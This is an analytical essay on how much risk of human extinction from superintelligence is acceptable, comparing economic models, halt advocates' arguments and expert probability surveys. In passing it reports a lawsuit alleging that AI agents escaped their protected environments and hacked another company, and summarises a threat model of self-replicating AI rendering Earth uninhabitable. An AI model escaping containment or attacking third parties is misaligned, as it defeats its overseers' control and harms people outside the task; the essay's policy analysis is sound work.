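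Extra years of life do not lose value as they accumulate, the way extra televisions do, and by extending lives AI would add the same thing that extinction takes away. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, going from 10% growth to infinite wealth raises the highest acceptable extinction risk by about two percentage points, while halving the death rate raises it by 24 points.

Growiec and Prettner report that most empirical estimates of the coefficient are above 1. If those estimates are right, the case for accepting a large risk has to rest on medical advances that extend life. An advocate of a halt who doubts that superintelligence would extend life much can accept Jones's reasoning and still reject any risk above a few percent.

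### A ceiling of 0.28%

Growiec and Prettner revisit Jones's question and get a much stricter answer. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 1.5, a discount rate of 3% and growth of 30% a year after a successful AI takeover, they find that the highest extinction risk worth accepting in a single gamble is 0.28% (one passage misprints it as 0.0028%). That limit rises to 45% with logarithmic utility and falls to about one in 87,000 with a coefficient of 2. They conclude that a planner acting for humanity would probably avoid transformative AI unless it were almost completely safe.

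Their result differs from Jones's mainly because they take life to be much better already. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the amount at which life would be worth nothing. With a coefficient of 1.5, that makes present life 99.5% as good as it could ever be, so no amount of wealth could justify a risk above half a percent. These figures also make a year of life worth about 430 times a year's consumption, whereas Jones uses a multiple of six. Replacing their multiple with Jones's, and changing nothing else, raises the ceiling from 0.28% to about 16%.

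The multiple of six is based on estimates of how much people value their own safety, but the 0.28% is a good guide only if people today are within half a percent of the best possible life. That is hard to believe of the United States and clearly false of the world as a whole.

Growiec and Prettner also leave longer lives out of their main calculation. They acknowledge that AI might protect humanity from pandemics or nuclear war, but argue that it might also make these more likely, and that such dangers are far smaller than the danger from AI itself. That is a reasonable answer about the background risk of extinction, but it doesn't answer Bostrom or Jones. They hope AI will reduce deaths from ordinary causes, which eventually kill everyone.

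### Future generations

Bostrom's surgery comparison fits each person better than it fits humanity. Without better medicine, every individual will die, like a patient with a fatal illness, but the species continues as children are born and faces only a background risk of extinction.

*A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) considers the same choice for humanity as a whole. In one example, the background risk is 0.1% a year and the danger from AI falls by 10% a year. If Bostrom's formula uses that 0.1% instead of the 2.5% of people who die each year, the ceiling on acceptable risk falls from 19% to about 1%. Binder points out that people who care mostly about their own survival will accept larger risks than are best for humanity.

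Counting future generations can also raise the ceiling. Jones considers a case in which AI halves the death rate and people give the distant future much more weight. The ceiling rises to about 91%, even with a coefficient of 3, because all later generations live longer too. In a simpler example, where AI doubles everyone's lifespan and wealth doesn't change, the ceiling is 50%.

Those high figures come from assuming that people must build AI now or never. If they can build a safer version in 50 years, someone born in 60 years loses nothing by the delay and has a better chance of being born. Concern for future generations is therefore a much stronger argument for waiting than for giving up superintelligence permanently.

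A defender of the person-affecting view can reply that someone who is never born misses nothing, while a sick person alive today has a great deal to lose. But Jones acknowledges that his models treat a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. He adds that many people instinctively consider the chance of extinction worse, which would lower the ceilings on acceptable risk.

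None of these calculations includes an outcome worse than extinction. A superintelligence that obeyed a cruel ruler, for instance, could keep people alive in misery for centuries, and longer lives would then mean more suffering. Anyone who takes that possibility seriously should lower the maximum risk they would accept.

### What people would choose

Häggström, who says Bostrom was a major influence on his views about AI, was shocked by Bostrom's paper. His first objection in *Full speed ahead!* is that the paper counts only people alive today, even though Bostrom's early work helped establish the idea that the far future matters enormously. Häggström calls the sentence in which Bostrom sets future generations aside "a kind of deniability clause", because it lets Bostrom disown reckless conclusions as mere calculations. He thinks Bostrom is responsible for choosing to publish this analysis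 first, when superintelligence might kill everyone before an analysis that includes future generations appears.

This complaint is more about Bostrom's conduct than his reasoning. Bostrom states the restriction openly and puts "Existing People" in his subtitle. But he also writes that developing superintelligence "is more like undergoing risky surgery" without repeating the restriction, and a policymaker could easily remember the comparison without it.

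Häggström's second objection applies even if only existing people count. Many of them care about more than the length and comfort of their own lives, and would be horrified at the thought of humanity ending. Bostrom does discuss concern for others, arguing that grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, while the young may want an earlier one for their grandparents' sake, so the two roughly cancel out. Häggström replies that this covers only affection between people alive now. He also cares about people who will live later, and the calculation omits that preference.

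He thinks the average person, if asked what chance of dying in 2030 they would accept for a life of 1,000 years, would dismiss the question as crazy rather than answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. This is a guess, not a survey result. People might well reject the question because they don't believe they could live 1,000 years, and answer differently if a doctor offered them a proven treatment with the same odds.

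What people already do to avoid death is some evidence of how they weigh the risk of it. Jones uses a standard American figure of $10 million for the value of a life, which implies that avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to an average person, more than a year's output per head. He also estimates that during the Covid pandemic the United States in effect spent about 4% of its national income to reduce a mortality risk of 0.3%. Both figures suggest that people take even small chances of death very seriously. They don't show what chance people would take in exchange for a much longer life, because nobody has yet been offered that choice.

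Bostrom cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. He uses it to rebut the view that 70 years or so of life are enough, since it shows that old people want to go on living. The study also suggests that people are reluctant to shorten their lives to improve them. Those who would give up a month at most valued a year in poor health at eleven-twelfths or more of a healthy one. Any ceiling on acceptable risk that assumes life would be twice as good after superintelligence therefore requires a benefit far greater than the end of illness.

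People also differ in what they stand to gain. Bostrom argues that a 75-year-old with cancer should want an earlier launch than a healthy 20-year-old should. Jones expects poor people to be more willing than rich people to gamble for higher living standards. But neither the sick nor the poor are likely to make the decision. Growiec and Prettner note that it may fall to a few political leaders and heads of AI companies, whose careers suggest an unusual tolerance for risk.

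Häggström's last objection is that Bostrom never mentions consent. He would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone launches a superintelligence. The surgery comparison supports him, because a surgeon may not operate on an unwilling patient, however good the odds. Even if Bostrom's figures are right, they show only that a person could sensibly agree to the operation.

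### A chance that might not return

Another argument for continuing is that a halt might never end. The LessWrong writer wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction. Progress currently depends on enormous investment, and investors are easily frightened. A pause would therefore probably cause an "AI winter", a long period with little money or interest, and restarting would be difficult. Bostrom similarly worries that people might keep postponing the launch whenever the date arrives, or that a brief moratorium might become a permanent ban.

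How much the risk of a permanent stop counts against a halt depends on how likely that outcome is and how much safer the halt would make AI. Suppose launching now carries a 50% risk of extinction, and a ten-year halt would cut that to 10%. On Bostrom's figures, launching now gives people an average of 700 more years of life. The halt gives them about 990 if it ends on time, even after allowing for those who die waiting, and 40 if it never ends. The halt is therefore better unless the chance of a permanent stop exceeds about 31%. If the halt did not make AI safer, any chance of a permanent stop would count against it.

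In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) thinks an extremely long stop is unlikely. She compares worrying about one to being on fire and not wanting anyone to put out the flames, in case you can never get warm again. If superintelligence is as valuable as its supporters believe, people probably won't forget about it.

Her argument is more convincing about a halt that only cuts off investment than about one with strict international enforcement. Investors can return, and wolajacy expects computer chips to keep improving during an AI winter, which would make it cheaper to start again. A treaty that closes every large data centre and restricts research might be much harder to undo, especially if the officials who enforce it have reasons to keep it going. The fear that a halt would become permanent is therefore partly a reason to write clear end conditions into it.

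### What each argument has to answer

Yudkowsky and Soares can argue for a halt without rejecting Bostrom's method. An extinction probability of 99% exceeds even his 97% ceiling for building superintelligence now rather than never. At 90%, his method favors building it now over never building it, but still supports a halt if waiting is an option. If the danger starts at 90% and falls by a tenth each year, his formula recommends a delay of about 15 years. They could not use his method to defend a permanent ban unless safety research was hopeless.

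The low-ceiling argument is harder to defend, because its advocates often treat the ceiling as common sense. Jones's ceiling for a gamble that halves the death rate is above 10%, a chance of extinction that sounds obviously unacceptable. Someone who rejects the 10% has to explain what is wrong with the gamble. They might doubt that AI would extend life so much, give weight to future generations, expect a safer chance later, or deny that AI companies have the right to take the risk for everyone else. These are all respectable reasons, but they lead to different ceilings. Someone who objects only to the lack of consent should accept the 10% if the world votes for it, while someone concerned about future generations might still refuse.

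Someone who accepts no risk of extinction has to reject Bostrom's comparison of futures rather than change his numbers, because the comparison gives a maximum acceptable risk of zero only if the benefits are negligible. They have to give avoiding extinction lexical priority, so that preventing any number of deaths from disease and old age could not justify any risk of it. The analogy of a plane with a 1% chance of crashing doesn't support this position, since many people would board the plane to escape a city where they were otherwise certain to die.

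## Which argument advocates rely on

Advocates of a halt seldom say how much risk they would accept, so readers have to infer it from their reasons. It helps to ask what chance of extinction an advocate gives and whether they would still want a halt if that chance were lower. It also helps to ask what comparison or principle they use to decide how much risk is acceptable, and whether they have an argument that doesn't depend on a probability.

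Few advocates of a halt refuse every risk of extinction. Most seem willing to accept a very low risk, but few name a limit, and several argue without giving any probability.

### Nine texts and four questions

Scher and colleagues wrote the most detailed proposal, the draft treaty that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in November 2025. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, from October 2025, is a single sentence that tens of thousands of people have signed. One signatory, the former British Defence Secretary Des Browne, gives his own reasons in *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* (2026), a commentary for the defence think tank RUSI.

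PauseAI wants a global pause with no fixed end. Holly Elmore explained its case on the Future of Life Institute Podcast, in *Holly Elmore on Pausing AI, Hardware Overhang, Safety Research, and Protesting*. The group also publishes a collection of estimates, *List of p(doom) values*. Stop AI, a civil-resistance group, has published a proposal for a permanent ban. In *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* (2024), one of its organisers comments line by line on a colleague's press release.

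Geoffrey Irving was chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. He makes his case in a TIME article, *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving, 2026), and in an interview from the same year, *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment*. The oldest text is a forum post, *Timelines are short, p(doom) is high* (Colbourn, 2023), whose title states its argument.

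| Text | Probability of extinction | Would a lower one be enough? | What sets the limit | Argument without a probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | "around a 10% chance", as the view of many experts | They already argue from "only" 10% | Safety rules in nuclear power and other industries | Success at alignment is "far from guaranteed" |
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | Silent | Silent | "broad scientific consensus" and "strong public buy-in" | The whole statement |
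| Browne | Silent | Silent | The 1945 bomb test, after physicists judged disaster "extraordinarily unlikely" | There is "no technical means in sight" of control |
| Elmore's basic case | Silent | The issue matters "well short of everyone dies" | "a reasonable guarantee of safety" | "we don't know what we're doing" |
| PauseAI's list | Other people's estimates, from Yampolskiy's to LeCun's | "However high your p(doom) is" | Comparisons with Russian roulette and other dangers | Companies should not "gamble with our future" |
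| Stop AI's proposal | No number, but AI "is going to cause our extinction" | Silent | Proof that AI "will stay safe forever" | Such evidence is impossible, "so we should never build it" |
| Stop AI's press release and the organiser's notes | "greater than 99%" | Yes, down to "some reasonably tiny % threshold" | The same threshold | Nobody has "a sound way of modelling" the danger |
| Irving | "about a 50% chance we all die" | "I'm not claiming precision" | A trade-off between time and "massively rolling the dice" | No "strong argument" that the companies' plans will work |
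| Colbourn | "~90%" | Yes, 10% is "~1B human lives lost in expectation" | A "global democratic mandate" | "Uncertainty over extreme risks alone justifies a stop" |

Stop AI's proposal is the only one of the nine that plainly demands complete and permanent safety. PauseAI's list and the *Statement on Superintelligence* could mean the same thing or something more moderate. The other six leave room for some risk, such as a tiny threshold, a trade-off, or a gamble that humanity votes to take. Scher and colleagues and Colbourn both say that a 10% risk, much lower than their own side's estimate, would still justify a halt, but this doesn't show how much risk they would accept. These nine texts are prominent or unusually explicit, so ordinary supporters of a halt may reason differently.

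### Arguing from 10% while believing much more

MIRI calls human extinction "the expected outcome" of building superintelligence with methods like today's. Scher and colleagues cite Yudkowsky and Soares's book at the start of their treaty but then set its claim aside. They note that experts disagree and that many put the chance of extinction at around 10%, and ask what governments should do if the chance is "only" that high.

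They answer that accepting a 10% risk would be "wholly inconsistent with how we manage other risks". Governments impose strict safety measures on nuclear power and other industries for dangers that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. Taken literally, this means dangers with a probability of a few hundredths of a percent that would kill a few thousand people at most.

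This is a good reason for strict rules but a weaker one for a halt, since governments do let nuclear power stations run. To justify a halt, Scher and colleagues also need the premise that nothing less would make AI safe enough. They argue that nobody knows how to align superintelligence, including the regulators who would have to judge whether a company had done it. Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026) relies on the same premise in calling for an international ban, arguing that other measures may reduce the risk, "but not to an acceptable level".

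The argument that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable still relies on some of the pessimism it was meant to avoid. Someone who believes the 10% figure presumably thinks AI will probably turn out safe, and might expect good regulation to cut the danger to 1%. They would then need a reason to prefer halting AI to regulating it.

Someone who believes extinction is 95% likely can still consistently argue from a 10% estimate. A doctor who expects a new drug to kill most patients can point out that a 10% death rate, the manufacturer's own figure, is already too high. The doctor can then show that the drug should stay off the market whoever is right, without endorsing the 10%. Scher and colleagues are also open about arguing this way. They cite the book's claim first and attribute the 10% to other people.

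The fallback argument needs a more modest claim about the danger but a stricter limit on how much danger is acceptable. Someone who would accept a risk of up to 33%, the ceiling in one of Jones's models, could be persuaded by Yudkowsky and Soares to support a halt, but not by the argument from a 10% risk.

A lower estimate also makes the drawbacks of a halt matter more. Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty "creates some pathways for authoritarian risk", although they think the present course creates more. Suppose the treaty removed all the danger from AI but brought a 5% chance of a permanent dictatorship, which people considered as bad as extinction. If AI had a 95% chance of killing everyone, the treaty would make disaster 19 times less likely. At 10%, the treaty would only halve the chance of disaster, and at 4% it would make disaster more likely. Someone who accepts the fallback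 may therefore want a much milder treaty than someone who accepts the original argument.

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has given different figures for different purposes. MIRI quotes him as saying that if he were advising governments, he would call a 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity within 20 years "a reasonable number". In April 2024 he said he actually thought the risk was "more than 50%". He might give governments the lower figure to allow for experts who disagree with him, which is sensible. But an official who hears only the 10% could easily mistake it for Hinton's own estimate.

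PauseAI's list contains a similar gap. Joep Meindertsma, the group's founder, appears to put the chance of doom at about 40%, since a note says the "remaining 60%" consists largely of "we can pause". If pauses account for more than half of that 60%, worlds without a pause make up less than 70% of the total. Doom accounts for 40 of those percentage points, so his estimate without a pause must be above 57%. Yet the page ends with an appeal to readers "however high" their own estimate is. Meindertsma seems to believe the high-probability argument, while his group invites people who don't believe it to join.

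Colbourn gives his main argument and his fallbacks in the same post. He puts the chance of doom at about 90% if companies build AI with general human-level abilities, and he attributes nearly all of the other 10% to exotic possibilities, such as the world being a simulation. He tells readers who think the danger is low that forcing even a 10% gamble on the world without a democratic mandate is "outrageous". But he would accept that a global vote could restart development even if experts still put the risk at 1% or perhaps 10%. At those levels he objects mostly to the lack of consent, so the conditions for ending the halt differ between his two arguments.

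Irving's 50% estimate leaves him with less need to argue that any chance of extinction is unacceptable, because 50% is far above the risk most people would accept. He presents the figure as a summary of unresolved disputes about what AI will be able to do, what goals it will have and how people will respond. He expects these disputes to stay unresolved until it is too late to change course, and concludes that "the time to pause AI development is now".

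In the interview he also acknowledges that a pause involves a trade-off, because stronger models would do more things better. But he thinks businesses have barely begun to use the models they already have, so the economy could keep growing for ten years without new ones. In Jones's comparison, people in a halted world that is already getting much richer have less to gain from the gamble, so the acceptable risk is lower. Irving expects enormous benefits from a safe superintelligence, including a solution to ageing, so this alone might not bring his ceiling below 50%. A temporary pause is easier to justify than a permanent ban. Even in Bostrom's timing model, the best choice is to wait nine years if a 50% danger falls by a tenth each year.

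### Arguments that need no number

The *Statement on Superintelligence* sets two conditions for ending its prohibition, scientific consensus and public support, but gives no probability of extinction. Its preamble lists extinction last, after concerns about people's economic role, freedom, dignity and control, and about national security.

Because the statement gives no probability, people who disagree about the danger can all sign it. Mowshowitz reports that Soares supports the statement but would have worded it differently. Soares thinks extinction is overwhelmingly likely, but someone who puts the chance at 5% could sign too. The statement doesn't specify how safe superintelligence has to be.

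*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) collects comments from signatories that differ on how much risk is acceptable. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants AI systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people". Jon Wolfsthal, a former adviser on the US National Security Council, would keep superintelligence locked up until developers know that it "cannot escape human control". Taken literally, both want zero risk. Russell describes the statement they signed as a proposal for "adequate safety measures". Mowshowitz, who also signed, thinks nobody can ever prove that a superintelligence is safe. He thinks people can only reduce its risk to an acceptable level, as they do with most things, because not building it also has major downsides.

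Critics tend to assume the strict meaning. In an exchange Mowshowitz recounts, the policy writer Dean Ball objected to requiring that developers first prove superintelligence safe, because he couldn't see how research would continue under that condition. Ball added that he would have stayed silent if the statement had simply said never to build it. A commenter on Mowshowitz's post asks whether any technology since fire has met both conditions. That is a fair challenge to a demand for unanimous agreement and perfect safety, but a much weaker one to Russell's version, since governments already require adequate safety measures for medicines and aircraft.

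The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* (2023) also avoids numbers. It calls for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but sets no limit on how much risk is acceptable. That helps explain how Hinton and Bengio, who later signed the call for a prohibition, could sign it alongside the heads of companies trying to build superintelligence. The Center's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* describes the 2023 statement as an attempt to establish a consensus about the risk, whereas the 2025 statement also calls for action.

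Elmore's argument is the clearest example of a case for halting that doesn't depend on an estimate of how likely extinction is. Her "most basic case for pausing AI" is that developers are building something they can't control and need time to learn how to control it. She puts the burden of proof on developers and says campaigners don't owe companies a list of conditions for resuming. If people discover that nobody can make superintelligence safe in advance, the pause might never end.

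Her remarks show that she would accept some gambles. She thinks a mad dash to build superintelligence might be worthwhile if aliens were certain to kill everyone in a year. She opposes rushing now because she thinks badly made AI is much more dangerous than pandemics, climate change or nuclear war. Someone who refused any chance of extinction from AI would have no reason to compare these risks. At one point, though, she does seem to reject all risk, saying that most people, if they understood what AI executives believe about the danger, would reply that "nothing makes that acceptable".

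She would also feel much better about going ahead if people had first spent perhaps a century trying everything to make AI safe, and a truly representative world vote had then chosen to take the risk. The second condition in the *Statement on Superintelligence* is similar. Hardin reports a poll in which 64% of Americans wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. *The perpetual technological cage* gives a related reason for signing, that without a global consensus everyone will share the risks but not the benefits. For these advocates, the acceptable risk depends partly on who makes the decision and who gains from it.

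Browne's comparison with the 1945 bomb test also implies that some risk is acceptable. He contrasts the physicists, who had calculated that disaster was extraordinarily unlikely, with today's AI scientists, who see no way to control AI smarter than people. The physicists were less sure than he suggests, but if the contrast supports a ban, a calculation showing a similarly tiny risk from AI should weaken the case for one.

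Andrea Miotti, the founder of the non-profit ControlAI, has argued for a ban in several essays. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (TIME, 2026) urges governments to act now instead of waiting for another warning shot. *The AI Ban We Need* (TIME, 2025) starts from the claim that no one knows how to control AI vastly more competent than any human. It cites ozone depletion as a threat that the world came together to stop. The comparison gives some reason to think countries can cooperate, but it doesn't help decide how large a risk justifies a ban. *We are closer to AI extinction than we think* cites a recent Anthropic model that can find and exploit security holes on its own as a sign that AI systems are themselves becoming threats.

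Miotti's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026) also argues from self-interest that no country gains from building AI that "could wipe out humanity". Browne says much the same. If "could" means any possibility, the claim is false, because a government that thought the chance was one in a billion might reasonably want the benefits. If it means a serious chance, the claim is plausible, but defending it requires an estimate of the danger and a view about how much danger is acceptable.

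Most arguments that seem to do without a probability still depend on a rough estimate of the risk. Ignorance about how to control a machine justifies stopping it only if there is good reason to think the machine dangerous. As evidence of danger, Browne cites warnings from Hinton, Bengio and the heads of AI companies. Russell supports the 2025 statement by saying that AI has a "significant chance" of causing extinction "according to its developers". Neither needs an exact figure, but both rely on other people's judgement that the chance isn't negligible.

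Advocates may need another kind of reason in court. Scripps News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze models, warning of 'catastrophic' risks* (2026) reports that four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in November 2026, seeking to freeze their models. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with things that have already gone wrong. It alleges that in July hundreds of AI agents escaped from their protected environments at OpenAI and hacked another company's online platform, and that OpenAI took days to notice. Incidents like this are evidence that companies can't reliably control their current systems. A judge could act on them without taking a view on extinction, but they are only indirect evidence of how likely extinction is.

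### What looks like zero tolerance

Stop AI comes closest to refusing all risk. The group argues in its proposal that building smarter-than-human AI to cure cancer or fix climate change makes no sense without proof that the AI will stay safe forever. Since no experiment could provide such proof, the group concludes that nobody should ever build such AI. Its proposal would also require officials at a new AI agency to believe that such AI can't be controlled, which would make it hard for them to respond to evidence that it can.

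The group also accepts very large sacrifices. Its proposal would eventually limit the training of neural networks to 10^12 computing operations, a trillionth of the limit in the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted. The group would phase out existing systems above that limit slowly enough to prevent infrastructure from collapsing, but adds that "infrastructure collapse is better than human extinction". This comparison is true but leaves out the probabilities. Certain collapse might be worse than a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction, unless reducing the chance of extinction takes priority over everything else, however small the reduction.

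Yet Stop AI asks people to accept these sacrifices because it thinks the risk is enormous. Its press release puts the chance of extinction above 99%, "because there is no way to prove" that AI won't eventually want something that kills everyone. Like Yampolskiy's argument, this wrongly treats a missing proof of safety as evidence that disaster is likely. Nobody can prove that a new bridge will stand forever, but that doesn't give it a 99% chance of falling down. Someone who accepts no risk of extinction also wouldn't need the figure to justify a halt.

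The organiser who annotates the release admits that the sentence is "a reasoning leap" and tries to supply the missing steps. The organiser argues that AI would become a huge population of machines and programs that copy and modify themselves, and that those best at surviving and spreading would multiply, as in evolution. Hardware needs different conditions from human bodies, including temperatures and chemicals that would kill people, so the population would gradually make the Earth uninhabitable for humans, whatever goals its designers had chosen. The organiser claims that no control system could prevent this indefinitely, and cites Yampolskiy's work on the limits of control.

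This is an argument that extinction is likely, but it depends on the doubtful premise that even a very capable AI could not control its own components. The organiser then offers a separate precautionary argument that people should not build the technology if nobody can show that the long-term risk is below "some reasonably tiny % threshold". This standard permits a small risk rather than requiring zero risk, and it puts the burden of proof on developers.

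Commenters mostly attack Stop AI's 99% figure. One warns that readers will notice nothing else and will dismiss the group when they find that only a fringe minority of experts agree. In the LessWrong discussion of the same post, another commenter wishes Stop AI would drop the figure because natural allies at PauseAI will have to say they disagree with it. A group that would accept only a very low risk has little to gain from such a claim, since a much smaller probability would justify the same ban.

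Advocates can also argue for a permanent ban on the grounds that superintelligence would harm people even if humanity survived. Stop AI writes that "human thought should always remain at the forefront of intelligence", and also objects to mass unemployment and the loss of purpose. Jones's formula puts the highest acceptable chance of extinction at 50% if success with AI would make the future twice as good as it would be under a halt. If lost jobs and freedoms mean that it would be only 25% better, the limit falls to 20%. If they make a surviving world with superintelligence worse than one without it, building superintelligence is unjustified under the formula even when the chance of extinction is zero.

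People who think the supposed benefits of superintelligence aren't worth having can reject any risk of extinction without believing that avoiding it outweighs every benefit, so they may be mistaken for believers in zero tolerance. Colbourn makes a milder version of their point, saying that the public doesn't want smarter-than-human AI and that people can have "an amazing future" without it. Better safety research would not answer either objection, but a convincing account of a good life with superintelligence might.

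### Similar estimates, opposite policies

A double-digit estimate of the risk doesn't by itself lead people to call for a halt. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Hinton puts the chance of extinction at 10–20%, that Elon Musk has put the risk as high as 20%, and that Dario Amodei of Anthropic sees a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Hinton signed the 2025 call for a prohibition. Musk signed the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause, but also runs a company that builds frontier AI. Amodei opposes a general pause.

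The estimates may differ partly because they measure different outcomes. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes Amodei's 25% as the chance of a catastrophe, not of extinction. But even if extinction accounted for only a fifth of that, its chance would be 5%, more than twice Aaronson's upper limit.

Amodei opposes a halt but supports other restrictions. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay from November 2026, he asks for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training. He also proposes waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Someone with a 25% estimate can consistently hold this position if they expect the measures to reduce the danger to an acceptable level, or if they think the benefits justify the danger that remains. Elmore favours the second explanation for AI executives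 in general. She says they are more willing to take risks and may believe that AI will bring something close to heaven.

Musk has given a different reason for taking part in the race to superintelligence. According to Scher and colleagues, he has indicated that it would go on without him. If so, he would lose his influence by leaving, without making anyone much safer. That reason can justify staying in the race, but not opposing a treaty that stops everyone. Scher and colleagues conclude that the companies need governments to stop them all at the same time.

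People with far higher estimates can also reject a halt. Colbourn's post claims that everyone who argues against one either expects powerful AI to take a long time or thinks doom is unlikely. In the first comment, evhub puts the chance of doom at around 80% and takes short timelines seriously, but still opposes a global stop as "basically unworkable". Evhub prefers government-enforced rules that require a company to stop scaling up its models when tests reveal dangerous abilities it can't handle. So even if the probability is above the ceiling and the danger is therefore unacceptable, a halt is justified only if it is also achievable and would work better than the alternatives.

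Irving traces his disagreement with Amodei to a technical question that he recalls the two of them sketching on blackboards at OpenAI in 2018 or 2019. Amodei thought that a model trained on good behaviour would keep behaving well when developers made it larger. Irving expects a "phase shift" when AI becomes more capable than the people supervising it, and points out that all the existing evidence comes from below that level.

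Irving gives an example from Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot project from about 2022. The researchers had trained a model to answer factual questions without saying racist things, and it did this fairly well. When they then taught it to write poetry, it was "very happy" to write horribly racist poems. One old chatbot doesn't show how a superintelligence would behave, and Irving accepts that newer models generalise better. But if he and Amodei agreed about how far good behaviour carries over to new situations, their estimates might be much closer, even if neither changed his mind about how much risk is acceptable.

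## Whether the probabilities can bear the weight

Irving puts the chance that everyone dies at about 50%, while LeCun puts it below 0.01%. Both know the technology well, yet their figures differ by a factor of at least 5,000, and neither is a measurement. The rule for halting compares the probability of extinction with a maximum acceptable level, so an argument that needs a precise probability is weak if nobody can supply one.

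### Surveys of AI researchers

The largest set of expert estimates is now three years old. It comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), for which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed people who had recently published at six leading AI venues. They ran the survey in October 2023 and received 2,778 replies. Nearly everyone estimated how good or bad the long-run effects would be if AI came to outperform human workers at every task. Many also answered one of three questions about extinction.

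| Outcome | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" long-run effects, such as extinction, if AI outperforms people at every task | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |
| Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, from future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, from people's inability to control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| The same, from future AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

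The means are well above the medians because a minority gave very high answers. On the first question, one person in ten put the chance at 25% or more. A campaigner and a sceptic can therefore accurately quote very different figures from the same survey. PauseAI's 14% matches the mean answer to the first question in the 2022 edition. That mean fell to 9% in 2023.

The question about control is a reason to distrust all of these numbers. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more likely than extinction by any route, yet its median estimate is twice as high. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but naming a specific danger may have made it seem more likely. Grace and colleagues also cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor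 of nearly a million depending on the wording. Those who first saw the odds of other rare events gave much lower answers.

Only 15% of the people contacted for the 2023 survey replied. The researchers had kept the invitation vague to avoid attracting people who were already worried, and they found no sign of a large bias. They accept that knowing about AI doesn't make anyone good at forecasting. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a smaller survey, finds that many skilled researchers have had little exposure to the central ideas of AI safety. In the 2023 survey, people who had thought more about AI risk gave higher estimates. The arguments may have persuaded them, or people who already find AI frightening may spend more time thinking about it. Another round took place in 2024, but AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey lists its results only as "coming soon".

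### Specialists and trained forecasters

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought specialists together with "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events. The median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The two groups spent months trying to persuade each other, with little effect. Individual answers varied far more than the medians, with the middle 90% of nonzero answers ranging from less than one in a million to 37%.

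Neither group has an obvious claim to be right. Superforecasters earned their reputations on questions that usually resolve within a year or two, and many of the specialists chose their field because AI already worried them.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts again in May and June 2026. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives their estimates of the chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. If AI progresses slowly, the median estimate is 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If progress up to 2030 is rapid, the figures are 5% and 10%. The chance of extinction should be lower, since most disasters of this size would leave survivors.

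In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks. The slow scenario already looks dated, at least for mental work, now that OpenAI's agents have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. An official who relied on the 2% would be using a forecast for conditions that probably no longer hold.

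Superforecasters think a serious AI disaster is likely. Their median chance of one that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050 is 70%, compared with 62% for the experts and 35% for the public. In their written reasons, forecasters disagreed about how likely a catastrophe was to become large enough to kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first.

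### Hubinger's "more than 10%"

A dispute in September 2026 showed how easily such estimates change as people repeat them. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced that he was leaving the industry. Fortune (2026) quotes him as writing that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He gave no probability, and the end of the decade was about four years away.

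Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and estimated the chance that AI will kill all humans by about September 2036. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* quotes him: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." The figure was his own, not Anthropic's, and it leaves out futures in which people survive but lose control. He also wrote that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and is "not clearly on track" to get one.

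News reports blurred Hubinger's estimate. Maxwell (2026) leaves out his "more than" in her headline, *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*. She also reports that he considers current risks low and that the 10% applies "without proper safeguards", but the sentence in which he gives the number has no such condition. An unconditional forecast already includes the possibility that developers find good safeguards in time. If Hubinger thinks they might, his estimate for a world without safeguards must be higher than the one he gave.

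Hubinger's estimate also covers a much shorter period than the survey's. A steady risk of 10% per decade would compound to 65% over a century, 13 times the researchers' median of 5%. But he may not expect a steady risk, since he might think the next decade is the most dangerous.

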